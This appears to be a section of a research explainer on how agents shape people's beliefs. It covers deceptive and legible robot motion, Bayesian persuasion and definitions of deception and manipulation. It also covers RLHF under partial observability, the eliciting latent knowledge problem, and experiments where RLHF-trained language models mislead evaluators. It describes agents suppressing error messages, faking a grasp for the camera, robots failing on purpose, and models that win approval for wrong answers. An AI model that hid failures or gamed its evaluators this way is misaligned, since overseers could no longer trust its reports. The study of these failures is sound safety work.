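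Dragan and colleagues tested this with 51 people, who each watched six movements, guessing the goal halfway through each one before seeing the rest. In the first round, exaggeration fooled everyone and the ambiguous path fooled about 40 per cent. By the last round, the ambiguous path fooled significantly more people than exaggeration (p < 0.01), although the two did not differ significantly over all six rounds. A third strategy began with a deceptive movement and then chose at random, with equal odds, between deceptive and legible ones. It fooled people more often than either of the others.

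That advantage probably wouldn't last. The random mix happened to contain four deceptive movements and two legible ones, so anyone who trusted every movement would have been wrong four times out of six. People mostly kept trusting this robot because it had sometimes shown them the truth. Dragan and colleagues expect that over many more rounds observers would be right about half the time, as they are with an ambiguous robot.

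A robot that can calculate how deceptive a path is can also score its ordinary paths, which Dragan and colleagues suggest could help it avoid misleading people by accident. But this check depends on the robot's model of the observer. The standard legibility formula chose the arm movement that misled people watching from the side, so it would not have flagged that movement as misleading.

### One movement, several audiences

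Some robots have both friendly and hostile observers. A delivery drone, for example, may need to show the recipient where it is going while hiding this from a thief. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) gives each observer an area they can see and a motive between −1 (hostile) and 1 (friendly). Its planner looks for a path that is legible to friendly observers and illegible to hostile ones, and weights each observer by the strength of their motive.

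When a friendly and a hostile observer see different areas, the planner can make the agent's goal clearer to the friendly one than to the hostile one. In one test, the straight path had a legibility score of 0.438 for both observers. The planner found a path that went through the friendly observer's area and avoided the hostile observer's. This path scored 0.540 for the friendly observer and 0 for the hostile one. The zero is partly a convention, because the method assigns no probability to the true goal when an observer has seen nothing, although that observer could still guess.

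The planner did much worse when one observer's area lay inside the other's. In one such scene, the friendly observer had a weight of 1 and the hostile one 0.25. The score fell from 0.442 to 0.400 for the hostile observer, but also from 0.431 to 0.390 for the friendly one. Both see the same movement in the shared area, and the planner models both as interpreting it the same way, so it can't mislead one without misleading the other.

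All these observers are formulas, and Yammanuru and colleagues did not test the paths on people. They found that the longer their optimiser ran, the more extreme the legible paths became. Dragan and Srinivasa introduced a trust region in 2013 to address this problem.

### Steering people with honest evidence

An agent can also steer people without presenting anything false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and convicts if guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must by law report the full result honestly.

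If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits, because innocence is more likely than guilt. If he establishes the truth in every case, she convicts 30 per cent of defendants. His best choice is a test that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The results for 100 defendants are as follows:

| | Test reports "guilty" | Test reports "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
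| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" report, 30 are guilty, so the probability of guilt is exactly 50 per cent and the judge convicts all 60. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the prosecutor prefers when she is indifferent.) She knows how the test works and why the prosecutor chose it, and convicting is still reasonable.

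The prosecutor can't get more than 60 per cent of defendants convicted. Honest evidence can move the judge's belief up or down in a single case, but her average belief over all cases must stay at 30 per cent. She convicts only when she believes guilt is at least 50 per cent likely, so if she convicts a share x of defendants, 0.5x can't exceed 0.3.

The test doesn't make the judge right more often. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she convicts all 30 guilty defendants but also 30 innocent ones, and acquits the other 40, so she is still right in 70 cases. Her 30 mistakes are now convictions of innocent people rather than acquittals of guilty ones.

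Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove a general result about the shape of the sender's reward. If the reward is a convex function of the observer's belief (one that curves upwards), the sender does best by revealing everything. If it is concave (curving downwards), the sender does best by revealing nothing. This result can be applied to the rewards from the first section:

- A reward equal to the observer's belief in one fixed conclusion, b(k), is a straight line. Its average is 0.3 whatever honest evidence the prosecutor presents, so he has nothing to gain from any test.
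- A reward for pushing the belief past a threshold, such as a conviction, can make partly informative evidence the best choice.
- A reward for true belief, b(τ), favours full disclosure. When the judge's belief in guilt is b, the defendant is guilty with probability b, which earns b, and innocent with probability 1 − b, which earns 1 − b. The average is b² + (1 − b)², which is convex. It comes to 0.58 with no evidence, 0.70 with the prosecutor's test and 1 with the full truth.

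This is a good argument for rewarding true beliefs where a designer can measure them. But it assumes that the observer applies Bayes' rule and knows how the sender chose the evidence. Neither assumption holds for people who misread a robot because they see it from the side.

Even a persuader who reports honestly needs an accurate model of the observer. If the judge convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least t, the highest possible conviction rate would be 0.3/t, which is 40 per cent for t = 0.75. A prosecutor who wrongly assumed a threshold of 50 per cent would design the test above, and this judge would convict nobody. The economist Robertson studied judges who mind a wrongful conviction more than they value a just verdict. He found that the prosecutor can benefit even when this aversion is extreme, but only if the prosecutor does not underestimate it.

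### What counts as deception, and what as manipulation

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) takes its definition of deception from philosophy. To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. The paper's test for intention can be applied to software. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if it would have had reason to act differently had the effect been certain to occur anyway.

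A robot that exaggerates its motion towards a decoy meets this definition. It takes the detour because doing so makes the observer falsely believe that the decoy is its goal, and if the observer already believed this, the robot could take the shortest path. A legible robot also takes a detour with the intention of shaping the observer's belief, but that belief is true, so the movement isn't deceptive. The prosecutor does not deceive the judge either, because the judge's belief in each case is exactly what the evidence supports. Ambiguous motion is meant to leave the observer uncertain, so it falls outside this definition, although Dragan and colleagues classify it as deception.

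A broader definition of deception does not require intention. It covers any system that systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, so it is easier to apply to a chatbot, whose intentions are hard to establish. The legible robot arm that misled people sitting beside it does not meet even this definition, because its planner was designed to give viewers a true belief and failed. Those viewers were just as wrong as if the robot had tricked them, so a designer who wants to protect people has to check what they end up believing as well as the purpose of the reward.

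Manipulation is harder to define than deception. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, 2023) organises earlier definitions around four factors: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it acts with intent, whether its influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Under the paper's own definition, which does not require harm, a system manipulates someone if it behaves as though it were pursuing an incentive to change them intentionally and covertly.

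By this standard, legible exaggeration is a borderline case. The reward gives the robot an incentive to change what the person believes, and the planner bends the path for that purpose. Whether the influence is covert depends on what the person knows. In the bottle game, three of the twelve players thought the arm had to move as it did for mechanical reasons. Someone who explains a legible movement this way ends up with a true belief about the goal, but doesn't realise that the robot is trying to influence them. If that is enough to make the influence covert, the robot is manipulating them even though the belief is true.

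One response is to make harm a condition as well, which would exclude the legible robot. But someone then has to decide what counts as harm and whose harm counts. In the prosecutor example, the judge is right as often as before, but the test harms the 30 innocent defendants. The other response is to accept the result and make the robot's influence open, by telling people that it swings wide to show where it is going.

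Such an explanation affects the three cases differently. The legible robot should become easier to read, because the observer now knows what the swing means. When there are two possible goals, a robot that always points to the decoy can no longer mislead the observer, as the repeated game suggests. The prosecutor loses nothing, because the judge already knows everything about the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow still describe the sender as "manipulating" the receiver's action, whereas Carroll and colleagues would not count influence this open as manipulation. The disagreement matters for AI systems because a developer could disclose exactly how a system selects its evidence and still leave people no better informed than the judge.

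### Changing the observer instead of the behaviour

A designer can also raise a predictability or legibility score by changing what people expect. If the habituation that Dragan and Srinivasa suggested in 2013 works, the observer model becomes accurate because people's expectations have changed to match it.

A year later Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, tested the idea with 25 participants, who watched 13 examples of a robot reaching for a bottle. Before and after, they saw three movements for each of several situations and picked the one they had expected. Their accuracy rose from 62 to 77 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It did not improve in situations at the edge of the range the examples covered.

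The researchers then changed the cost function so that the robot moved its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. With this less natural motion, accuracy rose only from 34 to 48 per cent. When the natural movement was among the options, people still chose it slightly more often than the kind they had just watched. Increasing the number of examples to 29 did not help. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) interprets this training as partly repetition, and argues that people also need counter-examples to understand the limits of what a robot does.

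Habituation can make people too confident, although it seems harmless because they know they are learning and what they learn is true. In another experiment, 16 people stood as close to the robot as they thought safe. After watching the examples, they stood about 19 centimetres closer on average, and eight stood too close. The increase in the number who overtrusted the robot was only marginally significant (p = 0.059), but the result led Dragan and Srinivasa to suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer.

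*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2020) treats a person's trust as a hidden quantity that the robot estimates and can influence. When the robot cleared a table with a human partner, it handled low-risk objects first to build trust. When the team would do better if the person trusted it less, it sometimes failed on purpose. A deliberate failure that looks accidental gives the person a false belief about that action, but it may also help them judge when to step in. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the failure is deception if the robot's plan depends on the false belief, even if the person benefits.

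In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) compared two assumptions about what people do when they distrust a robot's advice: they ignore it and decide for themselves, or they do the opposite. Under the second assumption, the robot's best policy was to manipulate the person's trust, which makes sense because a robot can steer someone who reliably does the opposite as easily as someone who obeys.

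This manipulation came from rewarding performance while assuming that distrustful people do the opposite of what they are told. To correct it, Guo and colleagues added a reward for gaining trust, and the robot then built trust without much loss in team performance.

This doesn't mean trust is safe to reward in general. In that model, the robot benefited from being distrusted, and the added reward counteracted that incentive. A reward for trust is the same whether or not the robot deserves it, so in other settings it could encourage the overconfidence that made people stand too close. Chen and colleagues also found that maximising trust alone does not always produce the best team performance.

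### The case for shaping beliefs

A robot that works near people can't really avoid influencing them, because they draw conclusions from its movements whether or not its designer has considered this. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) compared legible motion with predictable motion and with purely functional motion, which ignores the observer. Legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion. Functional motion could harm coordination, which made the work less efficient and gave people a worse opinion of the collaboration. If a robot's movements will influence people anyway, there is a strong case for planning them so that people form true and useful beliefs.

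The case for benign deception is weaker, but it has some merit. Athletes accept feints as part of the game, and one player in the bottle experiment judged the robot by that standard. Dragan and colleagues also mention rehabilitation robots that trick patients into exerting more force. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) point out in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* that misleading behaviour can arise without malice when a robot has a good model of its human teammate and a false belief would help the team. They compare the moral question with the one doctors face when deciding what to tell patients.

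In each of these cases, a shared goal or known rules make the deception easier to defend. An athlete agrees to the rules before the match, and a patient could agree in advance to exercises that include misleading feedback, but a pedestrian who misreads a delivery robot on the pavement has not agreed to anything.

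## Why does learning from human approval reward looking good?

People who rate an agent's work can only judge what they see of it, so their ratings can reward the agent for looking good when the work is bad. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the preference-learning method behind RLHF, describes an early case. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, and people compared video clips of its attempts. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

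The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but someone had to notice the trick first. The legible robot arm also misled people who saw it from the wrong angle, but its designer knew its goal and could check whether viewers had guessed it correctly. With the grasping robot, the reward came from the viewers' judgement, so training reinforced the behaviour that misled them.

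### From true return to apparent return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this kind of failure mathematically. They study RLHF under partial observability, where the person giving feedback (the evaluator) sees only part of what the agent did or caused. Their model has four main parts:

- G(s) is the true return of a sequence of states s. It adds up the rewards that the evaluator would give to each state if they knew everything, with later rewards counting for less if there is a discount.
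- O(s) is what the evaluator sees of that sequence, such as a video or a log file.
- B(s′ | o) is the evaluator's belief, meaning the probability they give to each possible sequence s′ after seeing o.
- G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all s′, is the apparent return. It is the return the evaluator expects, given what they saw.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 and a hand hovering in front of the object is worth 0. If both look the same on camera, and the evaluator is 80 per cent sure they are seeing a grasp, both have an apparent return of 8. The agent then has no reason to learn the real grasp, which is harder.

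When the evaluator compares two sequences, Lang and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring s to s′ is σ(β(G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′))). Here σ is the logistic function from the first section, and a larger β means that the evaluator picks the better-looking option more reliably. Standard RLHF uses the same formula but assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it interprets the choices as information about G. Solving the formula for the difference in scores gives

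(1/β) · log [ P(s preferred) / P(s′ preferred) ] = G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′)

The reward model therefore learns G_obs, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. J(π) denotes the average true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) denotes its average apparent return. With unlimited data, RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs.

This derivation assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that a given state always looks the same to the evaluator. Different states may still look alike, as the grasping and hovering hands do. If chance affected what the evaluator saw, the choice probability would be an average over possible observations, and the derivation would fail because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms.

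Lang and colleagues also assume that the evaluator calculates each option's expected return and tends to choose the option with the higher one. They call this assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad with real people.

The evaluator's belief B stays fixed while training changes the policy. If the evaluator knew the exact policy and applied Bayes' rule correctly, J_obs would equal J, even if they saw nothing. Likewise, the judge in the previous section knew how the prosecutor chose his evidence, so he could not change her average belief. But someone rating a model in training usually doesn't know its current policy. They interpret what they see using their expectations of how such a system behaves, and training can move the system away from those expectations.

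### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each sequence, the overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent one, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging these errors over everything a policy does gives Ē⁺ and Ē⁻. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures, relative to a reference policy:

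- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference policy. It looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J than the reference policy. The evaluator underestimates it less, but it performs worse.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" compares the policy that RLHF selects with the truly optimal policy. Its main theorem shows that if the selected policy has a lower true return and the optimal policy does not have the highest apparent return, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

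The proof is short. A sequence can't be both overestimated and underestimated, so E⁺ − E⁻ is always the apparent return minus the true return. Averaging over the policy gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The selected policy looks better than the optimal one but performs worse, so the right-hand side is larger for the selected policy. The left-hand side must be larger too, so Ē⁺ must be higher or Ē⁻ must be lower. If Ē⁺ is higher and the policy looks better, this is deceptive inflation. If Ē⁻ is lower and the policy performs worse, this is overjustification.

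For example, suppose that the optimal policy has a true return of 10 and an apparent return of 8, while the selected policy has a true return of 7 and an apparent return of 9. The apparent return minus the true return is −2 for the optimal policy and 2 for the selected one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result in terms of this gap, which must grow by at least as much as the true return falls. Here the gap grows by 4 and the true return falls by 3.

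Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Lang and colleagues base deceptive inflation on the broader definition of deception from the previous section. The agent doesn't need to have done anything wrong either. In one of their examples, the agent sometimes starts in a bad state by chance, and RLHF trains it to hide this even though doing so lowers the true return.

The theorem compares two policies, so a single policy's errors don't show whether it is a good one, since an optimal policy can look better than it is and a poor one can look worse. Lang and colleagues give an example with four outcomes, where the evaluator can't tell a from b, or c from d. Outcome a is the best but b is a disaster, so an agent trained with RLHF avoids both and chooses c. Outcome c looks slightly worse than it is because the evaluator can't rule out d, which is worse. This counts as overjustification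 because the evaluator would have underestimated a by much more. The agent does this by avoiding a good option that could be mistaken for a terrible one, not by explaining anything at length.

### How scepticism changes what the agent learns

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. A working installation adds 10 points, and a failed attempt subtracts 5.

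The agent can attempt the installation openly, or use a command that discards error messages. The log records a success either way, but it doesn't show a failure if the error messages were discarded. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so each one carries an extra penalty r, which is 1 in the calculations below.

If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, either the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or it hid a failure, for a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. Let h be the evaluator's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure. The apparent return of such a log is then

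(1 − h) · 1 + h · (−5) = 1 − 6h

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. The true returns are 1 for stopping, 3.5 for an open attempt and 3 for an attempt that hides errors, so the open attempt is best. Its apparent return is also 3.5, because its log leaves nothing out. The hiding attempt has an apparent return of 0.5 · 11 + 0.5 · (1 − 6h) = 6 − 3h, which is higher than 3.5 whenever h is below 5/6. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide its errors unless the evaluator is at least 83 per cent sure that a missing message means a hidden failure.

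In the table's second case, CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time. Stopping is then best, with a true return of 1, compared with −2.5 for an open attempt and −3.4 for a hiding attempt.

| Chance of success | Suspicion h | Apparent return: stop | Apparent return: open attempt | Apparent return: hiding attempt | RLHF selects | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | −2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | hiding attempt | open attempt |
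| 50% | 0.9 | −4.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 | open attempt | open attempt |
| 10% | 0.5 | −2.0 | −2.5 | −0.7 | hiding attempt | stop |
| 10% | 0.9 | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 | open attempt | stop |

In the first row, the hiding attempt is worth 3 but looks like 4.5, which is deceptive inflation. In the second row, a more suspicious evaluator solves the problem. In the last row, the same suspicion causes a different problem, overjustification. Stopping after the drivers is the right decision, but the evaluator suspects a hidden failure and underestimates the value of stopping by 5.4. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

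When success is this unlikely, RLHF doesn't produce the right policy at any level of suspicion. A hidden failure looks exactly like stopping, and a success looks much better, so trying and hiding any failure always looks better than stopping. Suspicion lowers the apparent return of honestly stopping as well as that of hiding a failure.

Hiding errors stops being worthwhile once the evaluator's suspicion h exceeds 5/(5 + r), where r is the penalty for a hidden failure. If the evaluator doesn't mind hidden failures (r = 0), the agent hides errors unless the evaluator is certain that a missing message means a failure. If r is 5, a suspicion just above 50 per cent is enough to deter it. Lang and colleagues trained agents with a simulated evaluator over a range of penalties and suspicions, and the learned behaviour changed exactly at this threshold.

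Lang and colleagues show that changing the ratings cannot always solve the problem. In another of their examples, the best action usually looks the same as a worse one, but occasionally leads to an outcome that looks different. If the ratings favour the usual appearance, RLHF selects the worse action, because it produces that appearance every time. If they favour the other appearance, RLHF selects a third action that always produces it. Either way, RLHF doesn't choose the best action, so the evaluator has to see more.

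### Paying to be believed

In a second installation task, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. A quiet installation logs only errors, so if the log doesn't mention NumPy, either the installation succeeded or the agent never tried. The agent can also produce a detailed log, which proves that the installation succeeded, but the evaluator would rather not read it.

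Installing only Python has a return of 1, quietly installing both Python and NumPy has a return of 6, and trying to install both but failing has a return of 0. A detailed log lowers the return by 1 when the installation succeeds. With even odds of success, the true return is 3 for the quiet attempt, 2.5 for the detailed one, and 1 for stopping after Python. When the log doesn't mention NumPy, its apparent return is 1 + 5d, where d is the probability the evaluator assigns to a quiet success.

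To a distrustful evaluator (d = 0.1), stopping appears to be worth 1.5, the quiet attempt 0.75 and the detailed attempt 2.5. RLHF therefore selects the detailed attempt, and the agent gives up some real value to prove that it did the work. To a trusting evaluator (d = 0.9), stopping appears to be worth 5.5, the quiet attempt 2.75 and the detailed attempt 2.5, so the agent learns not to install NumPy. The switch from the detailed attempt to stopping happens at d = 0.3.

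The quiet attempt is the best option, but RLHF does not select it at any level of trust, because stopping always produces a log without errors, while the quiet attempt does so only half the time. When the evaluator is trusting, stopping also meets both of Lang and colleagues' definitions, because it increases the evaluator's overestimation and removes the slight underestimation that a successful quiet installation would have caused.

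The detailed log resembles legible motion, because in both cases the agent sacrifices something to give a person a true belief. Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how much that belief helps the person. A robot's detour may be worthwhile if someone needs to reach for the other bottle. The evaluator in the NumPy task would rather not have the log, but it inconveniences them less than it raises the apparent return.

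Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who meets their adviser for an hour a week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour describing last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but they have no time left to plan.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

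Part of the problem is that standard RLHF assumes the evaluator saw everything. A designer who knew the evaluator's beliefs, B, could instead look for a return function that explains the evaluator's choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that several very different return functions may still fit those choices.

In the CUDA task, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent used a command that would have hidden an error. The evaluator's choices therefore depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. Suppose the evaluator considers them equally likely, and both are actually worth 11. The choices would be the same if a success without the hiding command were worth 1 and a success with it were worth 21. Training on those values would make the agent use the hiding command, even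 though the designer's model of the evaluator was correct.

Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity, and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ. The set ker B contains every change to the return function that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever the evaluator sees. The set im Γ contains every return function that comes from adding up rewards for individual states. A change in both sets doesn't affect any comparison, so no amount of feedback can rule it out.

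In the NumPy task, the ambiguity disappears. Logs with only one possible interpretation show that a failed attempt lowers the return by 1, and that installing Python and then failing to install NumPy has a return of 0, so stopping after Python must have a return of 1. When d is 0.1, the log that doesn't mention NumPy has an apparent return of 1.5. Since 1.5 = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 6, a designer who knows d can work out that a quiet success has a return of 6.

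Lang and colleagues tested this correction in a small experiment with four settings, two for each task. They fitted a reward to the choices of a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly, then computed the best policy for that reward. Ordinary RLHF selected a worse policy in all four settings, while the corrected version found the optimal one in three. The corrected version failed on the CUDA task with even odds of success. Ambiguity remained in both CUDA settings, and they attribute the success in the other one to luck. The theory therefore guarantees only the two NumPy results, and the experiment doesn't show whether the correction would work with real people.

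The policies the corrected version finds do not always look good. In one setting, the evaluator underestimates the learned policy by 5.4, but the agent still follows it because the designer has accounted for the evaluator's mistake.

This method requires a good model of what evaluators believe. Lang and colleagues prove that if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the return function, small errors in this model cause only small errors in the inferred return. Otherwise, some of the return functions that fit the feedback can lead to policies even worse than those from ordinary RLHF.

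Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball, because a person who watches a long computer session doesn't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. The rating is the sum of each feature's value to the evaluator, weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. If the designer knows that the evaluator believed the ball was in the robot's hand, the designer can count a good rating in favour of grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

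The ratings must still cover enough combinations of features. If evaluators saw only clips that looked both successful and smooth, or neither, their ratings would show the combined value of success and smoothness but not the separate value of each.

Lang and Forré show that the designer can use a richer set of features in place of the evaluator's exact list if a linear translation converts that set into the evaluator's features and matches the evaluator's beliefs about what they see. They suggest building the set from the internal representations of large AI models, but this proposal is preliminary and they have not tested it.

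All these corrections concern what the evaluator believes the agent has done. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes errors in that belief from misprediction, where someone misjudges how an AI system's answer will affect them later. A customer may read every word of a chatbot's advice and still give it a good rating before finding out that it led them to buy the wrong product.

### Asking the model what happened

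A designer might ask the AI system what really happened instead of modeling the evaluator's beliefs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a system to answer truthfully. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that uses the model to choose actions whose results look good. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras. The model may contain the information that the cameras have been tampered with, even though the images it predicts look fine.

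In the standard example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. The designer trains a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the prediction model's internal state. People supply the correct answers for situations that they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training:

- A direct translator finds the relevant information in the prediction model and puts it into human terms.
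- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the camera images and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers as long as people judge the situation correctly. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing picture and we ask whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". In Lang and colleagues' terms, the human simulator reports the evaluator's belief B instead of the actual state. If the training questions include cases where people were fooled, the human simulator matches those people's answers better than the direct translator does, so training favours it. So asking the grasping robot whether it had grasped the object would not have helped if the same viewers had marked its answers.

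The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, held a contest for solutions. One strategy in the center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and the other with the camera hacked. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the strategy would reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. In 2024 Lang and colleagues still described the general problem as unsolved.

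Later work tries to get the truth from inside the model, without relying on the answers that people approve of. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using examples without tampering to find the normal reason why the diamond appears on camera. For a new prediction, the designer then checks whether the diamond appears for the same reason. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* instead uses probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for patterns that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false.

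### Hiding information to help

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an assistant that shares a person's goals can have reason to hide information from them. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows exactly what that reward depends on. An action interferes with observations if it leaves the person less informed than another available action that is otherwise equivalent.

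Sharing a goal often does lead to openness. In one example, an assistant can install CUDA with or without a log. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Suppose the installation works half the time. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, they run it only after a success and get 0.5 on average. The best assistant turns on the log and reveals its errors, because the person needs the information to make a good decision.

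Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons why the same kind of assistant might sometimes interfere:

- It may know something that the person doesn't. Suppose someone asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with their other software. If it can't tell them directly, it does best to remove the incompatible versions from the list.
- It may need to learn what the person wants. If someone cares much more about getting a graphics-focused computer than about the brand of its processor, a choice between two processor-focused machines won't reveal this. The assistant could disguise one of them as a graphics-focused machine to see which the person picks.
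- It may help an imperfect decision-maker by making a choice simpler. In one example, two settings differ in value by either 1 or 7. A long manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. If the person makes more mistakes when the difference seems small, they get about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

Whether removing versions from the list counts as interference also depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one, while someone who doesn't know the assistant's policy just sees a shorter list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere in this sense. But the person's strategy in that pair may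 be unrealistic. For instance, they might have to use their choice of processor as a secret code to tell the assistant whether they prefer graphics-focused machines.

In a simulation, a person chose one of five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers, one the person could see and one the assistant might see. The assistant could hide the person's number for some products to steer them towards others. When the assistant had no private information, hiding anything made the result worse. The more it knew, the more numbers it could usefully hide, but hiding too many removed information the person needed. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five numbers, in effect making the choice itself.

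These results make it hard to judge an agent only by whether it hides information. The agent that discards error messages and the assistant that shortens the list both remove lines from a person's screen. The agent does it because the person will then overestimate its work, while the assistant does it because the person will choose better. An observer who sees only the edited screen can't tell which reason applies.

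Emmons and colleagues assume that the assistant shares the person's goals, which developers of real systems can't take for granted. The disguised computer gives the person a false belief if they take it at face value, even though the assistant is trying to help. Emmons and colleagues prove that free and reliable communication removes the need to interfere in the first two cases, because the assistant can say which versions are compatible and the person can say what they prefer. They caution that real communication takes time and that people and assistants may misunderstand each other. Even free and reliable communication doesn't remove the need to interfere in the third case, because a person who makes mistakes with a long manual may still do better with a summary.

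## Do models rewarded for human reactions learn to mislead people?

In several experiments, training a language model on people's reactions made it more misleading, but the researchers did not all measure the same thing. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends televisions, and training on customers' ratings makes it more misleading. That could mean any of the following:

- People accept wrong answers more often. A larger share of the customers who get a bad recommendation believe it.
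- The model's statements are less true. The assistant claims more often that a television has a feature it lacks.
- The model intends to deceive. It makes the false claim because the customer will believe it.

A model can persuade more people by arguing better, even if it is wrong as often as before. It can also make more false claims without anyone believing them. Researchers need only the facts to measure how true a model's statements are, but they need human judges and a set of known right answers to find out whether people accept more wrong answers. Neither result reveals what the model intends, and evidence of that is much harder to get.

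### Approval from evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared approval with correctness on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program that counted as correct only if it passed every official test (34 on average).

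The models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, had about 7 billion parameters each and were far weaker than today's leading systems. The researchers first trained them to imitate good examples and then applied RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers with arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots.

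For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that evaluators mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. Passing these tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49).

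Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For reading, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
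|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After RLHF, evaluators approved about two thirds of the wrong reading answers, and with the first reward model their judgments were wrong more than half the time. Compared with the model before training, the outputs looked better and people overestimated them more, which seems to be what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

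After RLHF, the error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of the evaluators, depending on the reward, although they had not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540). Their comments suggest that wrong answers, which had often contradicted themselves, had become more coherent. One evaluator was certain that a program was correct after it passed all four tests they had written, but it passed only 27 per cent of the official tests.

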